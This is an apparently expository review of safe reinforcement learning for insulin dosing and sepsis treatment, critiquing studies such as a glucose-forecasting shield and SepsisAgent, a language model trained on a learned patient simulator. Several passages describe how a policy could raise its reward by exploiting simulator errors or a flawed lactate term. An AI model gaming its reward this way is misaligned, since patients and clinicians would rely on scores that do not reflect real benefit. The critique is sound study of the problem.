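An experiment can at least measure how well a policy works on patients who differ from those it trained on. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) tested eight "safe" reinforcement learning algorithms this way for diabetes. Such algorithms maximize the expected return while trying to keep a second total under a limit. In this study, the second total rises when glucose is too low or too high.

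The simulator extends the UVA/Padova equations to cover exercise, daily rhythms and type 2 diabetes, in which the body still makes some insulin but responds to it weakly. It simulates three kinds of diabetes (type 1 with an insulin pump, type 2 with a pump, and type 2 without one) in children, adolescents and adults. Every five minutes, the policy can recommend a dose of insulin, a meal or both. The task is easier than dosing without meal reports, because the policy receives the size of the next scheduled meal up to three hours ahead. The virtual patients also follow every recommendation that the simulator's rules allow.

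For each of the nine groups, Kwon and colleagues trained every algorithm on a single virtual patient for 5 million steps, or about 48 years of simulated time, and tested each one for seven days on other patients from the simulator's cohort. In the table below, the first two columns of numbers give average time in range across the groups. The last three give the percentage-point change in time in range produced by a safety check, which the next part describes.

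| Algorithm | Training patient (%) | Unseen patients (%) | Gain from check: type 1 | Type 2 with pump | Type 2 without pump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3 | 76.7 | +4.7 | +13.5 | +5.2 |
| CUP | 89.4 | 77.7 | −0.2 | +4.2 | +3.7 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1 | 75.4 | +3.1 | +3.5 | +5.4 |
| CRPO | 84.9 | 74.5 | +7.8 | +8.0 | +11.8 |
| PPO-Lag | 85.3 | 75.2 | +8.1 | +14.2 | +4.5 |
| RCPO | 83.0 | 74.1 | +6.9 | +12.7 | +0.9 |
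| TRPO-Lag | 82.8 | 74.4 | +5.8 | +4.1 | +0.7 |
| PCPO | 36.7 | 38.8 | −0.1 | +2.0 | +2.9 |

On unseen patients, seven of the eight algorithms lost between 8 and 13 percentage points of time in range, and their average glucose risk rose by between 1.6 and 2.8 on the index described earlier. All seven had met the targets of more than 80% time in range and a risk below 5 on the training patients, but none met either target on the unseen ones. The eighth, PCPO, improved slightly, but this means little because it had failed to control glucose even in its training patients.

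Each algorithm trained on patient 1 of its group. Some of the drop may instead occur because those patients happen to be easier to treat than the rest, in which case any policy would do worse on the others. Training on another patient and testing on patient 1 would separate the two explanations.

### A forecast before each dose

Kwon and colleagues then added a check, which they call a shield, that runs at the moment of treatment. It pairs each of the policy's most probable insulin doses with every possible meal size and uses a neural network to forecast the patient's glucose for the next two hours. The network has learned a set of basic glucose curves. For each patient, it finds the mixture of curves that best fits recent readings, so it can adapt without retraining.

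The clinical limits for glucose are 70 and 180 mg/dL. The shield uses stricter limits to allow for forecasting errors, and discourages any action that would take glucose below 80 or too close to 180. Other rules apply at lower readings.

| Current glucose (mg/dL) | Forecast check | Other rules |
|---|---|---|
| Below 60 | Off | The shield calls for rescue carbohydrate, such as 15 g, and opposes all insulin |
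| 60 to 70 | Off | The simulator refuses insulin |
| 70 to 80 | Off | The shield discourages all but the two lowest dose settings |
| 80 to 180 | On | The shield discourages all but the two lowest dose settings |
| Above 180 | On | None |

The check is off for readings between 60 and 80 because small amounts of noise in that range made the shield overreact and repeatedly recommend rescue carbohydrate. Kwon and colleagues rely on the policy alone there, which is uncomfortable because that is where a mistaken dose has the least room for error. The simulator reduces the risk by blocking insulin below 70, but at a reading of 75 the policy can still give a small dose without a forecast.

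The shield also makes dangerous doses less likely without ruling them out. It subtracts 5, 10 or 15, depending on the algorithm, from the score that determines a dose's probability. Suppose the policy gives a dangerous dose a 90% chance and safe alternatives the other 10%. With a penalty of 5, the dangerous dose still has about a 6% chance. With 10 or 15, its chance is close to zero.

Kwon and colleagues prove a guarantee for the actions that the shield permits. If, with a probability of at least 1 − α, the forecast never overestimates glucose by more than 10 mg/dL during the two hours, then a permitted action keeps glucose at or above 70 mg/dL with at least the same probability. This is because the true value must be at least 70 if the lowest forecast is at least 80 and the forecast is at most 10 too high.

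So the guarantee depends on the forecasts, and the paper's figures for forecast error are hard to reconcile. The forecaster's overall root mean square error is 4.4 mg/dL, less than half the margin of 10, and its mean absolute error is 2.8. Yet a breakdown by patient group lists mean absolute errors between 8 and 30. These may be squared errors, which would fit the overall figures. If the label is correct, the average error is larger than the margin in five of the nine groups, including all three with type 1 diabetes.

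### What the check achieved

The gains of 13 to 14 percentage points in the paper's abstract come from two algorithms, CPO and PPO-Lag, in type 2 patients with pumps. With the shield, these patients spent 95% of their time in range under CPO and 93% under PPO-Lag. For type 1 diabetes, the paper reports an average gain of about 6 points, which matches the average for only the six algorithms that improved. The average across all eight is 4.5 points. Among type 2 patients without pumps, glucose became more variable under three algorithms even though time in range rose slightly. Kwon and colleagues suggest that rescue meals cause this by raising glucose suddenly.

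Forecasting did much better than simple rules. Kwon and colleagues compared their forecasting shield with a rule-based one that uses only current glucose, its trend and the insulin still active. In type 1 patients treated by CPO, the rule-based shield cut the rate of hypoglycaemic events from 12.4% to 1.8%, but raised the rate of hyperglycaemic events from 0.3% to 7.1%. Large corrections caused lows, which triggered rescue meals, which caused new highs. The forecasting shield reduced hypoglycaemic events less, to 5.5%, but high readings remained rare.

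The "unseen" patients come from the same simulator as the training patients. They differ in characteristics such as insulin sensitivity and absorption, but they are simulated with the same equations, and the forecasting network was also trained on simulated records. If those equations left out insulin's late effect, the policy, the shield and the test would all share the mistake, and the shield would let the fast plan through. The experiment therefore measures how well a policy handles differences between patients, but not how well it handles errors in the simulator. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that unannounced meals or acute stress could invalidate the forecasts, and call for tests on real clinical data.

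*MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for sepsis, has a milder form of this limitation. It fits a separate simulator to each patient's hospital records and tests policies on simulators that were not used in training. These simulators at least reflect different real people, but each combines the same simplified equations with a learned correction, and the records cover only what happened under the treatment the patient received.

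### Training on varied patients

Performance in the testbed dropped partly because Kwon and colleagues used only one training patient per group, to imitate a shortage of patient data. Virtual patients are easy to generate, so a developer can instead vary the patient's parameters from one training episode to the next, a method roboticists call domain randomization. The policy then maximizes its average return over the whole range of parameters.

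*GzDRL* (2026) illustrates the benefit with a simulated drone that balances a pendulum. One policy trained on a drone with fixed properties, while another trained on drones whose mass, inertia and motor response varied by up to 10%. On 1,000 test flights with varied drones, the second policy earned an average reward of 643, compared with 440 for the first. It had earned slightly less during training, 398 compared with 428, because its task was harder. The test drones, like Kwon and colleagues' patients, came from the simulator.

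The range is hard to choose. *Shaping Laser Pulses with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the choice as brittle, since too narrow a range leaves the policy unprepared and too wide a range lowers its performance. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) adds that excessive variation can make a policy overcautious even on an ordinary robot, and that training on implausible combinations of parameters can lead it to learn the wrong behavior. An insulin policy that had to be safe for extremely sensitive patients might underdose everyone else.

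Averaging can also hide harm to a minority of patients. If one policy returns 9 for 95% of patients and −9 for the rest, its average is 8.1. Training to maximize the average would select it over a policy that returns 7 for everyone.

Varying a model's parameters can make up for some errors in its structure. In biotechnology, *Reinforcement learning for robust dynamic metabolic control* (2025) varies reaction rates partly to cover assumptions that are wrong or too simple. But this works only if some of the variations resemble the real error. Varying insulin sensitivity might imitate a leaking infusion set, which also makes insulin seem weaker, but it would not reproduce the effect of a hormone that the model omits and that matters only when glucose is low.

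### Penalties for uncertainty

A developer can train several versions of a learned patient model and see where their predictions disagree. Versions trained on the same records usually agree about common treatments and diverge where examples are scarce. When training the treatment planner, the developer then subtracts a penalty for disagreement from the predicted return.

Suppose three versions of the simulator predict returns of 6.5, 7 and 7.5 for a usual dose, and 1, 9 and 14 for a rare one. The rare dose has the higher average, 8 compared with 7. If the standard deviation is subtracted from each average as a penalty, the usual dose scores about 6.6 and the rare one about 2.6. The policy then chooses the usual dose, even if the rare one would have been better for the patient.

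*Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) uses a variant of this penalty for robot control. Several networks estimate the future return, and the penalty is the average of the estimates multiplied by their standard deviation and by a weight of 0.01, so it scales with the size of the return. A developer would have to change the formula for glucose control, because glucose rewards are often negative and a negative average would turn the penalty into a bonus for uncertainty.

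The versions can also agree and still be wrong. They may all treat patterns caused by doctors' treatment habits as effects of a drug, and the penalty will then be small because they share the error.

Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, object that such penalties limit what a policy can learn about unfamiliar situations, and try to repair the model instead. A person picks the more realistic of two simulated sequences, and training makes the model more likely to produce it. When the sequences were chosen at random, it took around a million comparisons to match what a model learned from 1,000 real transitions. Asking about the situations where the model was most uncertain worked better. With 1,600 comparisons, accuracy in a ten-by-ten maze rose from 87.6% to 97.2%, although a program that knew the right answers made the choices in place of a person.

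The method relies on errors that people recognize at once, such as someone walking through a wall. Some physiological errors are equally obvious, but leaving out insulin's late effect would not be.

### Shorter horizons

Another defence, suggested by the safe-horizon formula, is to plan fewer steps ahead so that errors have less time to accumulate. Spieler and Behnke simulate only three steps and use a learned estimate for the value of everything afterwards, though that estimate has its own errors.

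A shorter planning horizon reduces the damage from a wrong simulator, but it makes the objective less faithful to what the patient needs, because in medicine the harm may come after the last planned step. Three five-minute steps would cover only 15 minutes of an insulin dose that acts for hours. Even with a perfect simulator, the insulin adviser from the opening example would do badly if it planned only as far as the halfway reading, because only the fast plan has reached the target band by then.

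### Fitting the simulator against the policy

Developers usually fit a learned simulator by minimizing its average prediction error. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, argue that this is the wrong target, because a simulator can be accurate 99% of the time and still fail at one crucial step that a policy learns to revisit. They look instead for the simulator with the smallest possible value of

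max over policies π of |J_real(π) − J_sim(π)|

A simulator can be improved through a contest in which one side looks for the policy whose return the simulator predicts least accurately, and the other corrects the simulator. Finding that policy directly would be very hard, but Dann and colleagues show that a developer can approximate the search with ordinary reinforcement learning, by training a policy whose reward is the simulator's one-step error. This policy learns to reach situations that the simulator predicts badly. The developer records what really happens there, refits the simulator and repeats the process.

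The method was tested on five simulated control tasks whose training data contained few examples of difficult situations, such as a leg hitting the ground. It reduced errors in those situations by a factor of 1.55 to 2.2 compared with ordinary fitting. On a pendulum task, the error in the sensitive region fell from 0.178 to 0.081, even though the average error, which ordinary fitting minimizes, rose from 0.055 to 0.076.

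In a second experiment, Dann and colleagues trained new policies entirely inside the finished simulators and tested them on the original tasks. Policies trained in the new method's simulators performed close to optimally in all four tasks, while those trained in conventionally fitted simulators failed in three.

Each method first collected a million steps of experience from the environment it was meant to copy. At five minutes per insulin step, that would be nine and a half years of one person's treatment under a policy that deliberately chose the doses with the least predictable effects, which no hospital could allow. A developer could instead run the same contest between a fast learned simulator and a slower mechanistic one, but the learned simulator would then reproduce the mechanistic one's errors about patients.

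## Training a language model on a learned model of sepsis

Developers of sepsis simulators rely on records of what doctors have already done, because no hospital could collect new experience the way Dann and colleagues' method requires. In May 2026, Wu and colleagues introduced SepsisAgent, a language model trained on such a simulator. It also uses the simulator's forecasts when making each treatment decision.

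### Fluid, vasopressors and measures of illness

About 49 million cases of sepsis occur each year, according to the international treatment guideline *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (Belley-Cote, De Waele and colleagues, 2026). When an infection leads to sepsis, blood vessels widen and leak, blood pressure falls, and the organs receive too little blood. Doctors treat the infection, refill the vessels with intravenous fluid, and narrow them with vasopressors, drugs such as norepinephrine. Too much fluid can flood the lungs or harm the kidneys, and high doses of vasopressors also carry risks.

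The reward depends on two measurements. The Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) scores six organ systems from 0 to 4 each, for a total of 0 to 24, and a higher total means a greater risk of death. Lactate is an acid that builds up when tissues are short of oxygen, and a level above 2 mmol/L is a warning sign.

SepsisAgent has 25 possible treatments, each combining one of five fluid levels with one of five vasopressor levels. The levels range from none to very high, based on percentiles of recorded doses. To put different products on one scale, Wu and colleagues convert vasopressors to equivalent doses of norepinephrine and weight fluids by how much they expand the blood volume. For instance, a millilitre of 25% albumin counts as five millilitres of ordinary saline.

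### The patient model and its forerunner

The 20,092 stays come from MIMIC-IV, a public collection of records from a Boston hospital. The data for each stay run from a day before sepsis begins to two days after. About a third of the patients died within 90 days. The 42 variables include vital signs, laboratory results, age and other illnesses. Within each four-hour step, Wu and colleagues average vital signs such as blood pressure and take the last laboratory result. They fill gaps by carrying the previous value forward.

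The design follows *medDreamer*, in which Xu, Perera and colleagues (2025) trained a conventional neural-network policy on a learned model of 21,233 sepsis patients. Their model treats a missing test as information, since doctors order fewer tests for patients who seem well. They first trained the policy on sequences of 50 real steps followed by 10 imagined by the model, and then on 15 imagined steps at a time. The real steps were meant to keep the policy close to actual practice, but a version trained only on imagined steps scored the same on both estimates they reported for it.

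They estimated that their policy would reduce mortality from 23.44% to 14.25%, a fall of 9.19 percentage points, though they give the fall as 11.19 in the text. The 14.25% is also below the lower bound of its confidence interval, 14.6%. No patient was treated using the policy, so these figures are estimates from the same kind of records used to train it.

Wu and colleagues' simulator is a small recurrent network that reads a patient's history one step at a time and updates a running summary. One part of the network uses this summary and a proposed treatment to predict the next value of each physiological variable, with a margin of uncertainty. Another part reads 48 hours of states and treatments and predicts whether the patient will die within 90 days.

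Given one patient who died and one who survived, the network assigns the higher risk to the one who died about 80% of the time. Its average error in predicting the next state is 0.316, apparently in standardized units. That figure is hard to judge because Wu and colleagues do not compare it with the error from simply predicting no change. That prediction would do well on laboratory results, since many "next" values are the last result carried forward.

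*PatientWM* (Kan, Peng and colleagues, 2026) adapted this patient model to a different task, predicting acute events over the next six hours and death within a day. The adapted model ranked patients correctly 79.7% of the time on MIMIC-IV and 66.3% on the older MIMIC-III. The paper's own model did only slightly better, at 79.9% and 68.4%, so the simulator seems to predict about as well as comparable models. To train a policy, though, it also has to predict what would have happened under a different treatment.

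### What past care can teach about other treatments

The network makes a forecast for all 25 combinations in every state, including those that no similar patient received. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) points out that estimates for rarely given treatments are extrapolations, and that choosing the treatment with the highest estimate favours these treatments. Overestimating a rare treatment's benefit will lead a policy towards it, while underestimating the benefit will do little damage.

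Some treatment changes never appear in patient records. *Intervention Granularity Matters* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 945,707 hours of intensive care and found groups of treatment components that always appear together, such as the settings of a dialysis machine. A model trained on these records has no examples of one such component changing alone and may treat that change as noise.

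Common treatments have a different problem, which epidemiologists call confounding by indication. Doctors start a vasopressor because a patient's blood pressure is low and not recovering. *TWICE* (2026), which describes another intensive-care model, warns that a network trained on records of such treatment may therefore predict that the drug lowers blood pressure.

Suppose 100 patients have the same recorded blood pressure, 60 mmHg. Without a vasopressor, the half who are recovering would rise to 70 and the half who are getting worse would fall to 50. The drug adds 8 mmHg in either case. Doctors can tell the groups apart at the bedside, and they treat 40 of the patients who are getting worse but only 10 of those who are recovering.

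| | Getting worse | Recovering | Average next pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vasopressor | 40 patients, reaching 58 | 10 patients, reaching 78 | 62 |
| No vasopressor | 10 patients, reaching 50 | 40 patients, reaching 70 | 66 |

A network that cannot distinguish the two groups learns that the drug lowers blood pressure by 4, when the drug actually raises it by 8. More records of the same kind would only make the network more confident in the wrong estimate. Richer data on each patient would help, but averaging over four hours discards some of it, because a pressure that fell from 70 to 50 and one that rose from 50 to 70 both become 60. The mortality forecast can have the same error, so a policy could raise predicted survival by withholding the drug.

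A network's predictions can also be almost unaffected by treatment. *Sign-Constrained Intervention Effects for Domain-Generalizable ICU World Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which replacing the recorded doses with zeros or shuffling them barely changed the prediction error of 81 patient models. According to the paper, when dose and severity rise together, the estimated effect of the drug can shrink to zero or take the wrong sign.

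A simulator can predict outcomes accurately without having learned what the treatment does. Koyun (2026), in *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?*, trained a model on past clinical trials to predict the difference in outcome between treated and comparison patients. For yes-or-no outcomes, the model's error was 21% lower than that of a trivial guess, while a copy trained without any information about the treatment had an error 30% lower than the guess. A large language model that read the trial protocols lost accuracy when Koyun hid the treatment, so this test can detect knowledge of treatments when a model has it.

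Wu and colleagues report no such test of their simulator, and passing it would not show that the simulator had learned the effects of treatments correctly. When Kan and colleagues removed treatments from their own model, the share of patients it ranked correctly fell from 80% to 61%. But a treatment also indicates how ill the doctor thought the patient was, so a model can rely heavily on that information and still get the direction of a drug's effect wrong.

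*Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) argues that records of past care can never show that a patient simulator is accurate without further assumptions, such as that the data are free of confounding. But they can show that a simulator is wrong in particular situations. *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* (2023) tested a mechanistic simulator, the Pulse Physiology Engine, in this way, using the records of 11,677 sepsis patients.

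Some later systems give the learned model less influence. *ClinSDT* (2026) uses it only to screen small changes to what doctors did, and discards any change whose effect is too uncertain. Pei and colleagues train a language model to imitate doctors' choices and use a second network to pick among its suggestions. Both designs reduce extrapolation to rare treatments, but neither would filter out a confounded estimate for a common treatment.

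### Forecasts without training

Wu and colleagues first gave the simulator to three general-purpose language models, with mixed results. The doubly robust estimate fell by about half for Gemini-3-Flash, while the WIS estimate rose for all three models. On a third off-policy estimate, WPDIS, all three got worse. They also gave dangerous overdoses of vasopressor slightly more often.

Adding a short summary of treatment guidelines cut overdosing below its original level in every model. For o3, the rate fell from 1.72% of decisions with the simulator alone to 0.24%, and all three estimates improved. Gemini-3-Flash still scored lower on all three than it had with neither the simulator nor the guidelines.

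Wu and colleagues attribute the failures to the models prioritizing a quick rise in blood pressure and overlooking the harm from continued high doses. In one case, a patient had received very large amounts of fluid for most of a day, along with high doses of vasopressor. Lactate had fallen from 3.9 to 1.5, but blood pressure had just dropped from 81 to 60. More treatment would improve the next blood pressure reading but risk overloading the patient with fluid. Wu and colleagues present SepsisAgent, unlike o3, as having avoided this mistake.

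Four people trained in emergency medicine, two of them doctors, checked the failures found in a sample of 241 patients. Overdosing occurred in 7.1% of episodes with o3, 7.8% with Gemini-3-Flash and 10.3% with GPT-4.1-mini. With SepsisAgent, it occurred in two episodes, or 0.8%.

### Three stages of training

SepsisAgent starts from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open-weight language model with 4 billion parameters. In the first stage, it was trained on about 100,000 written examples. Each analyses a patient's condition, predicts whether the patient will die in hospital and whether they will need vasopressors within 24 hours, and recommends a treatment. GPT-4.1 was shown the real doctor's decision before writing each analysis, and was told to make the reasoning lead to that decision without mentioning that it had seen it.

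The second stage used about 1,000 longer examples to teach the model to consult the simulator. GPT-4.1 again wrote the examples, in which it proposed treatments, read the simulator's forecasts and ended with the doctor's actual choice. The examples show how to query the simulator but are a poor guide to using its answers, because the doctor's choice was fixed before the simulator made any forecasts.

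The third stage was the only one in which the forecasts could change which treatments the model tended to choose. SepsisAgent treated simulated patients from start to finish, and GRPO made the choices in higher-scoring episodes more likely. This stage used about 3,000 patient trajectories and stopped after 300 updates. The simulator generated both the patient's progress and the outcome, so a policy could raise its score by exploiting the simulator's errors.

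### The reward, term by term

The largest part of the reward is for the outcome, with smaller amounts at each step.

| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Patient survives | +15 |
| Patient dies | −15 |
| SOFA stays the same, above zero | −0.025 |
| SOFA rises | −0.125 per point |
| SOFA falls | +0.125 per point |
| Lactate changes by Δ mmol/L | −2 × tanh(Δ) |
| Treatment violates the guideline rules | −10 |
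| Model keeps querying the simulator without deciding | −5 |

The tanh function barely alters small changes but flattens large ones, so the lactate term can add or subtract at most 2 points. Wu and colleagues multiply the total by 0.1 and clip the result to between −2 and 2.

Survival and death are 30 points apart, so each point equals about 3.3 percentage points in the chance of survival. As the reward is written, a policy could accept a 33-percentage-point drop in the chance of survival to avoid a single guideline penalty. The paper calls the penalty fixed but doesn't say whether it applies once per patient or at every violation. Either way, the cutoff limits the penalty. A patient who dies after one violation already scores −2, so further violations don't lower the score.

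The guideline penalty may also help keep the policy from learning from the simulator's errors. One rule requires vasopressors when blood pressure stays below 65 mmHg despite fluid, so a policy that withheld them because of a confounded forecast would lose points. But the rules come from the 2021 guideline, and the reward could penalize a policy that followed the 2026 edition, which suggests a target of 60 to 65 mmHg for patients aged 65 or over.

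The reward depends far more on lactate than on SOFA. A 1 mmol/L fall in lactate earns 1.52 points, as much as a 12-point improvement in SOFA. The standard SOFA score also rises when a patient starts a vasopressor, so the reward slightly discourages using the drug even when it works.

The step rewards date from a 2017 system that learned directly from hospital records. In *Sepsis World Model*, Kiani, Wang and Xu (2019) tried the same reward terms in an early learned simulator. When they rewarded only survival, the policy chose nearly the same treatment every time. Adding the SOFA and lactate terms produced a more realistic mix of treatments, although simulated stays were still much too short. They suspected that the simulator had overfitted to a few treatments that happened to precede good outcomes in the records.

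### Whether the step rewards preserve the best policy

Potential-based shaping preserves the best policy because its bonuses cancel. Wu and colleagues' reward formula has no discount, so under such shaping the bonuses would sum to zero over any path that returns a patient to an earlier state. Each of the three terms can be checked against this condition.

The reward for changes in SOFA meets this condition. A patient whose score goes from 8 to 10 and back loses 0.25 points and then regains them. The penalty for an unchanged SOFA doesn't meet it, but the effect is small. Twelve such steps subtract only 0.3 points, equivalent to a drop of one percentage point in the chance of survival.

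The lactate term has a more important flaw: it rewards slow recovery more than fast recovery, while a doctor would want the opposite. If lactate falls from 5 to 2 in a single step, the policy earns 2 × tanh(3) = 1.99 points. If it falls by 1 mmol/L in each of three steps, the policy earns 3 × 1.52 = 4.57 points. A sudden rise from 2 to 5 followed by the slow fall even earns a net 2.58 points, although the patient ends up back at the starting point, much like the cyclist who collected bonuses by riding in circles. A real patient's lactate would be hard to steer in this way, but a learned simulator might allow it.

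Even without tanh, the terms would not be neutral, because the policy keeps the reward they add when the episode ends. In the current reward, the slow fall in lactate is worth as much as 15 percentage points of survival. Lower lactate usually accompanies recovery, so rewarding it may be reasonable, but it changes the objective as well as speeding up learning.

### Results on 725 patients

Wu and colleagues compared the policies on 725 held-out stays. The first three columns of numbers are off-policy estimates, where higher is better, and the rest are percentages. Underdosing means giving little or no fluid and no vasopressor when blood pressure is below 55 mmHg. Overdosing means giving a high dose of vasopressor when blood pressure is above 95 mmHg. DDQN, AI Clinician and WD3QNE are earlier systems without a language model.

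| Policy | Doubly robust | WIS | WPDIS | Overdosing | Underdosing | Follows guideline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SepsisAgent | 10.01 | 11.14 | 23.40 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 97.95 |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 7.79 | 7.34 | 18.76 | 2.13 | 0.62 | 78.00 |
| o3 with simulator and guidelines | 9.46 | 10.27 | 22.95 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 96.91 |
| WD3QNE | 8.72 | 12.07 | 23.20 | 1.49 | 1.11 | 87.60 |
| AI Clinician | 5.98 | 9.94 | 9.88 | 2.34 | 0.53 | 87.24 |
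| DDQN | 8.69 | 6.19 | 15.11 | 1.01 | 0.67 | 82.79 |
| Clinicians | 5.06 | 5.27 | 10.82 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 94.76 |

SepsisAgent has the best result in every column except WIS, where WD3QNE is ahead. SepsisAgent leads by only 0.2 on WPDIS, and Wu and colleagues give no margins of error.

The untrained model's score is a reason to doubt the estimates. On the doubly robust estimate, a 4-billion-parameter model with no training in sepsis care scores well above the clinicians, although it overdoses patients 11 times as often. The clinicians' score of 5.06 is almost exactly what 15 points for each survival and −15 for each death would give at the 33% mortality in the records. On the same scale, the untrained model's 7.79 would mean about 24% mortality, and SepsisAgent's 10.01 about 17%. Better dosing of fluid and vasopressors is very unlikely to halve deaths from sepsis, and an untrained small model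 is even less likely to prevent more than a quarter of them.

The safety results are more direct because they depend on the doses the model recommended, not on estimated outcomes. Guideline adherence was part of the reward, so a high score there mainly shows that training worked. The reward did not include the unsafe-action measures, but underdosing overlaps with the rule on low blood pressure, so overdosing is the more independent test. At about 12 decisions per patient, SepsisAgent's rate works out to roughly 12 overdoses in total, compared with 16 for the clinicians. SepsisAgent was far safer than the untrained model, but its advantage over the clinicians on this measure is only about four decisions.

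The next table shows the effect of each stage. The last two columns give scores for predictions made without the simulator, where 100 is perfect.

| Training completed | Doubly robust | WIS | WPDIS | Follows guideline (%) | Unsafe actions (%) | Predicting death | Predicting vasopressor need |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.79 | 7.34 | 18.76 | 78.00 | 2.75 | 45.0 | 61.7 |
| Stage 1 | 9.21 | 7.17 | 19.56 | 88.01 | 1.09 | 50.3 | 65.1 |
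| Stages 1 and 2 | 8.99 | 6.81 | 19.61 | 96.89 | 0.51 | 46.6 | 63.7 |
| All three | 10.01 | 11.14 | 23.40 | 97.95 | 0.22 | 53.5 | 68.8 |

Most of the safety improvement came from imitating written examples, before any reinforcement learning, while most of the gain in WIS and WPDIS came from the third stage. More accurate simulators also seemed to help somewhat. When a transformer replaced the recurrent network, the doubly robust estimate rose to 12.06 and WIS to 12.10, but WPDIS fell to 22.10.

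SepsisAgent also had the highest doubly robust and WIS estimates on 2,862 patients from MIMIC-III, although WD3QNE was ahead on WPDIS. Wu and colleagues call this an out-of-distribution test, but both collections come from the same hospital and their years overlap, so it provides little evidence about patients elsewhere.

### One patient in detail

One example complicates Wu and colleagues' description of their agent as cautious. They print it in full except for some repetitive steps. A 76-year-old man arrives with slightly raised lactate and adequate blood pressure. SepsisAgent requests forecasts for three fluid levels without vasopressors and chooses very high fluid. The last column shows the state the simulator then returned.

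| | On arrival | Forecast: low | Forecast: medium | Forecast: very high | After very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate (per minute) | 63.9 | 50.9 | 60.6 | 81.6 | 53.7 |
| Mean blood pressure (mmHg) | 69.8 | 70.3 | 80.7 | 82.6 | 77.1 |
| Lactate (mmol/L) | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Platelets (thousands per µL) | 151 | 58.8 | 220.3 | 180.5 | 130.8 |
| Urine over four hours (mL) | 600 | 55.6 | 1,719.3 | 679.3 | 701.4 |

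The forecasts are implausible as effects of fluid. Going from a low to a medium dose would not almost quadruple a patient's platelets in four hours, or multiply urine output by 31. The last two columns describe the same patient and the same dose, yet the predicted heart rates differ by 28 beats per minute. These numbers look like separate random draws, although the paper describes the forecast as the network's average prediction. The simulator also returned a negative level of a liver enzyme, which is impossible.

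SepsisAgent chose very high fluid because the forecast for that option showed the best lactate and blood pressure four hours later. Wu and colleagues criticize the untrained models for this same short-term reasoning, and in this case much of the difference between the options may have been noise.

At hour 48, the agent was still prescribing very high volumes of fluid, which it justified as suitable for "the early phase of sepsis management". The man's urine output had fallen from 600 to 185 mL per four hours, and his creatinine, a measure of kidney function, had risen from 1.1 to 1.6 mg/dL. The agent found no evidence of acute kidney injury, although a creatinine rise of 0.3 mg/dL within 48 hours is a standard criterion for it. The simulator then reported that he was well enough to leave intensive care. The overdosing measure does not count this fluid because it covers only vasopressors.

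### Whether the model learned patient dynamics

Wu and colleagues conclude that practice with the simulator taught the language model how patients' conditions change, because the model then predicted death and vasopressor need better even when it could not consult the simulator. Its score for predicting death rose from 45.0 to 53.5, and its score for predicting vasopressor need rose from 61.7 to 68.8, on the scale used in the table of training stages.

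The first stage taught both tasks directly, so part of the improvement comes from ordinary supervised learning. The third stage is better evidence because its reward did not depend on these predictions. It raised the two scores by 6.8 and 5.1 points, but the second stage had lowered both, so some of that gain may be recovery of earlier learning. The final scores are 3.2 and 3.7 points higher than those after the first stage.

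Even so, both tasks involve predicting which patients are in danger, and a model can do that from the severity of the illness without knowing what any treatment does. Whether a patient receives a vasopressor also depends on the doctor, so a model can improve on that task by learning doctors' habits. The results support the modest claim that simulator training improved the model's prognoses. To show that it had learned how patients respond to treatment, Wu and colleagues would have to change the dose and compare the effect the model predicts with a reliable measurement of that effect.

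Randomized trials provide such measurements because they assign treatments at random. *TWICE* reports that the developers of HealthFormer, a patient model for use outside intensive care, compared its simulated treatment effects with 41 published trial results. Wu and colleagues cite a trial that restricted intravenous fluid in septic shock, and they could test whether their simulator reproduces the trial's result.

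## Judging sepsis policies from records of past care

Wu and colleagues scored SepsisAgent by off-policy evaluation, using the records of patients whom doctors had treated without it. Researchers have commonly judged learned sepsis policies this way since 2018, when Komorowski, Celi and colleagues introduced the AI Clinician in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*.

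### The AI Clinician

The AI Clinician recommends doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressor every four hours. Komorowski and colleagues built it from 17,083 intensive-care admissions in MIMIC-III. They used 48 variables to assign each four-hour stretch of each record to one of 750 patient states, then counted how often each of 25 dose combinations led from one state to another. These counts form a simple learned patient model. They then used policy iteration, a standard procedure, to find the treatment in each state with the highest expected return. Survival added 100 points, death subtracted 100, and the discount factor was 0.99 per step.

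The researchers repeated this for 500 ways of sorting the patients and kept the policy that looked most reliably good on held-out records. Its median estimated value was 84.5 on 79,073 admissions from other US intensive care units, compared with 56.9 for the doctors.

These scores can be converted into death rates. A patient who survives after a full 72-hour record of 18 steps earns 100 × 0.99¹⁷, or 84.3 points. With hospital mortality at 16.4%, the doctors would average about 57 points, very close to their score. The policy's 84.5 would mean that almost nobody died, which is even harder to believe than the halving of deaths that SepsisAgent's score implied. Komorowski and colleagues themselves note that attempts to develop new sepsis treatments had failed for 10 to 15 years.

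They also found that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones, and rose as the gap widened. A simpler explanation is that the sickest patients receive large doses that change quickly, so their doses can differ more from any recommendation.

### Reweighting other people's patients

The estimate of 84.5 came from a form of importance sampling, a method that gives more weight to patients whose treatment resembled what the new policy would have chosen. Let π_b be the doctors' policy and π_e the policy under evaluation. The probability of a particular record under the doctors' policy is

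P_b = p(s₀) × ∏ π_b(aₜ | sₜ) p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

where p(s₀) is the probability of the patient's starting state and ∏ means that the terms for all the steps are multiplied together. Under the new policy, only the treatment probabilities change. Dividing one probability by the other therefore cancels everything about how patients respond, and leaves a weight

w = P_e / P_b = ∏ π_e(aₜ | sₜ) / π_b(aₜ | sₜ)

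If G is a record's return, the importance sampling estimate from n records is

V_IS = (1/n) × Σ wᵢGᵢ

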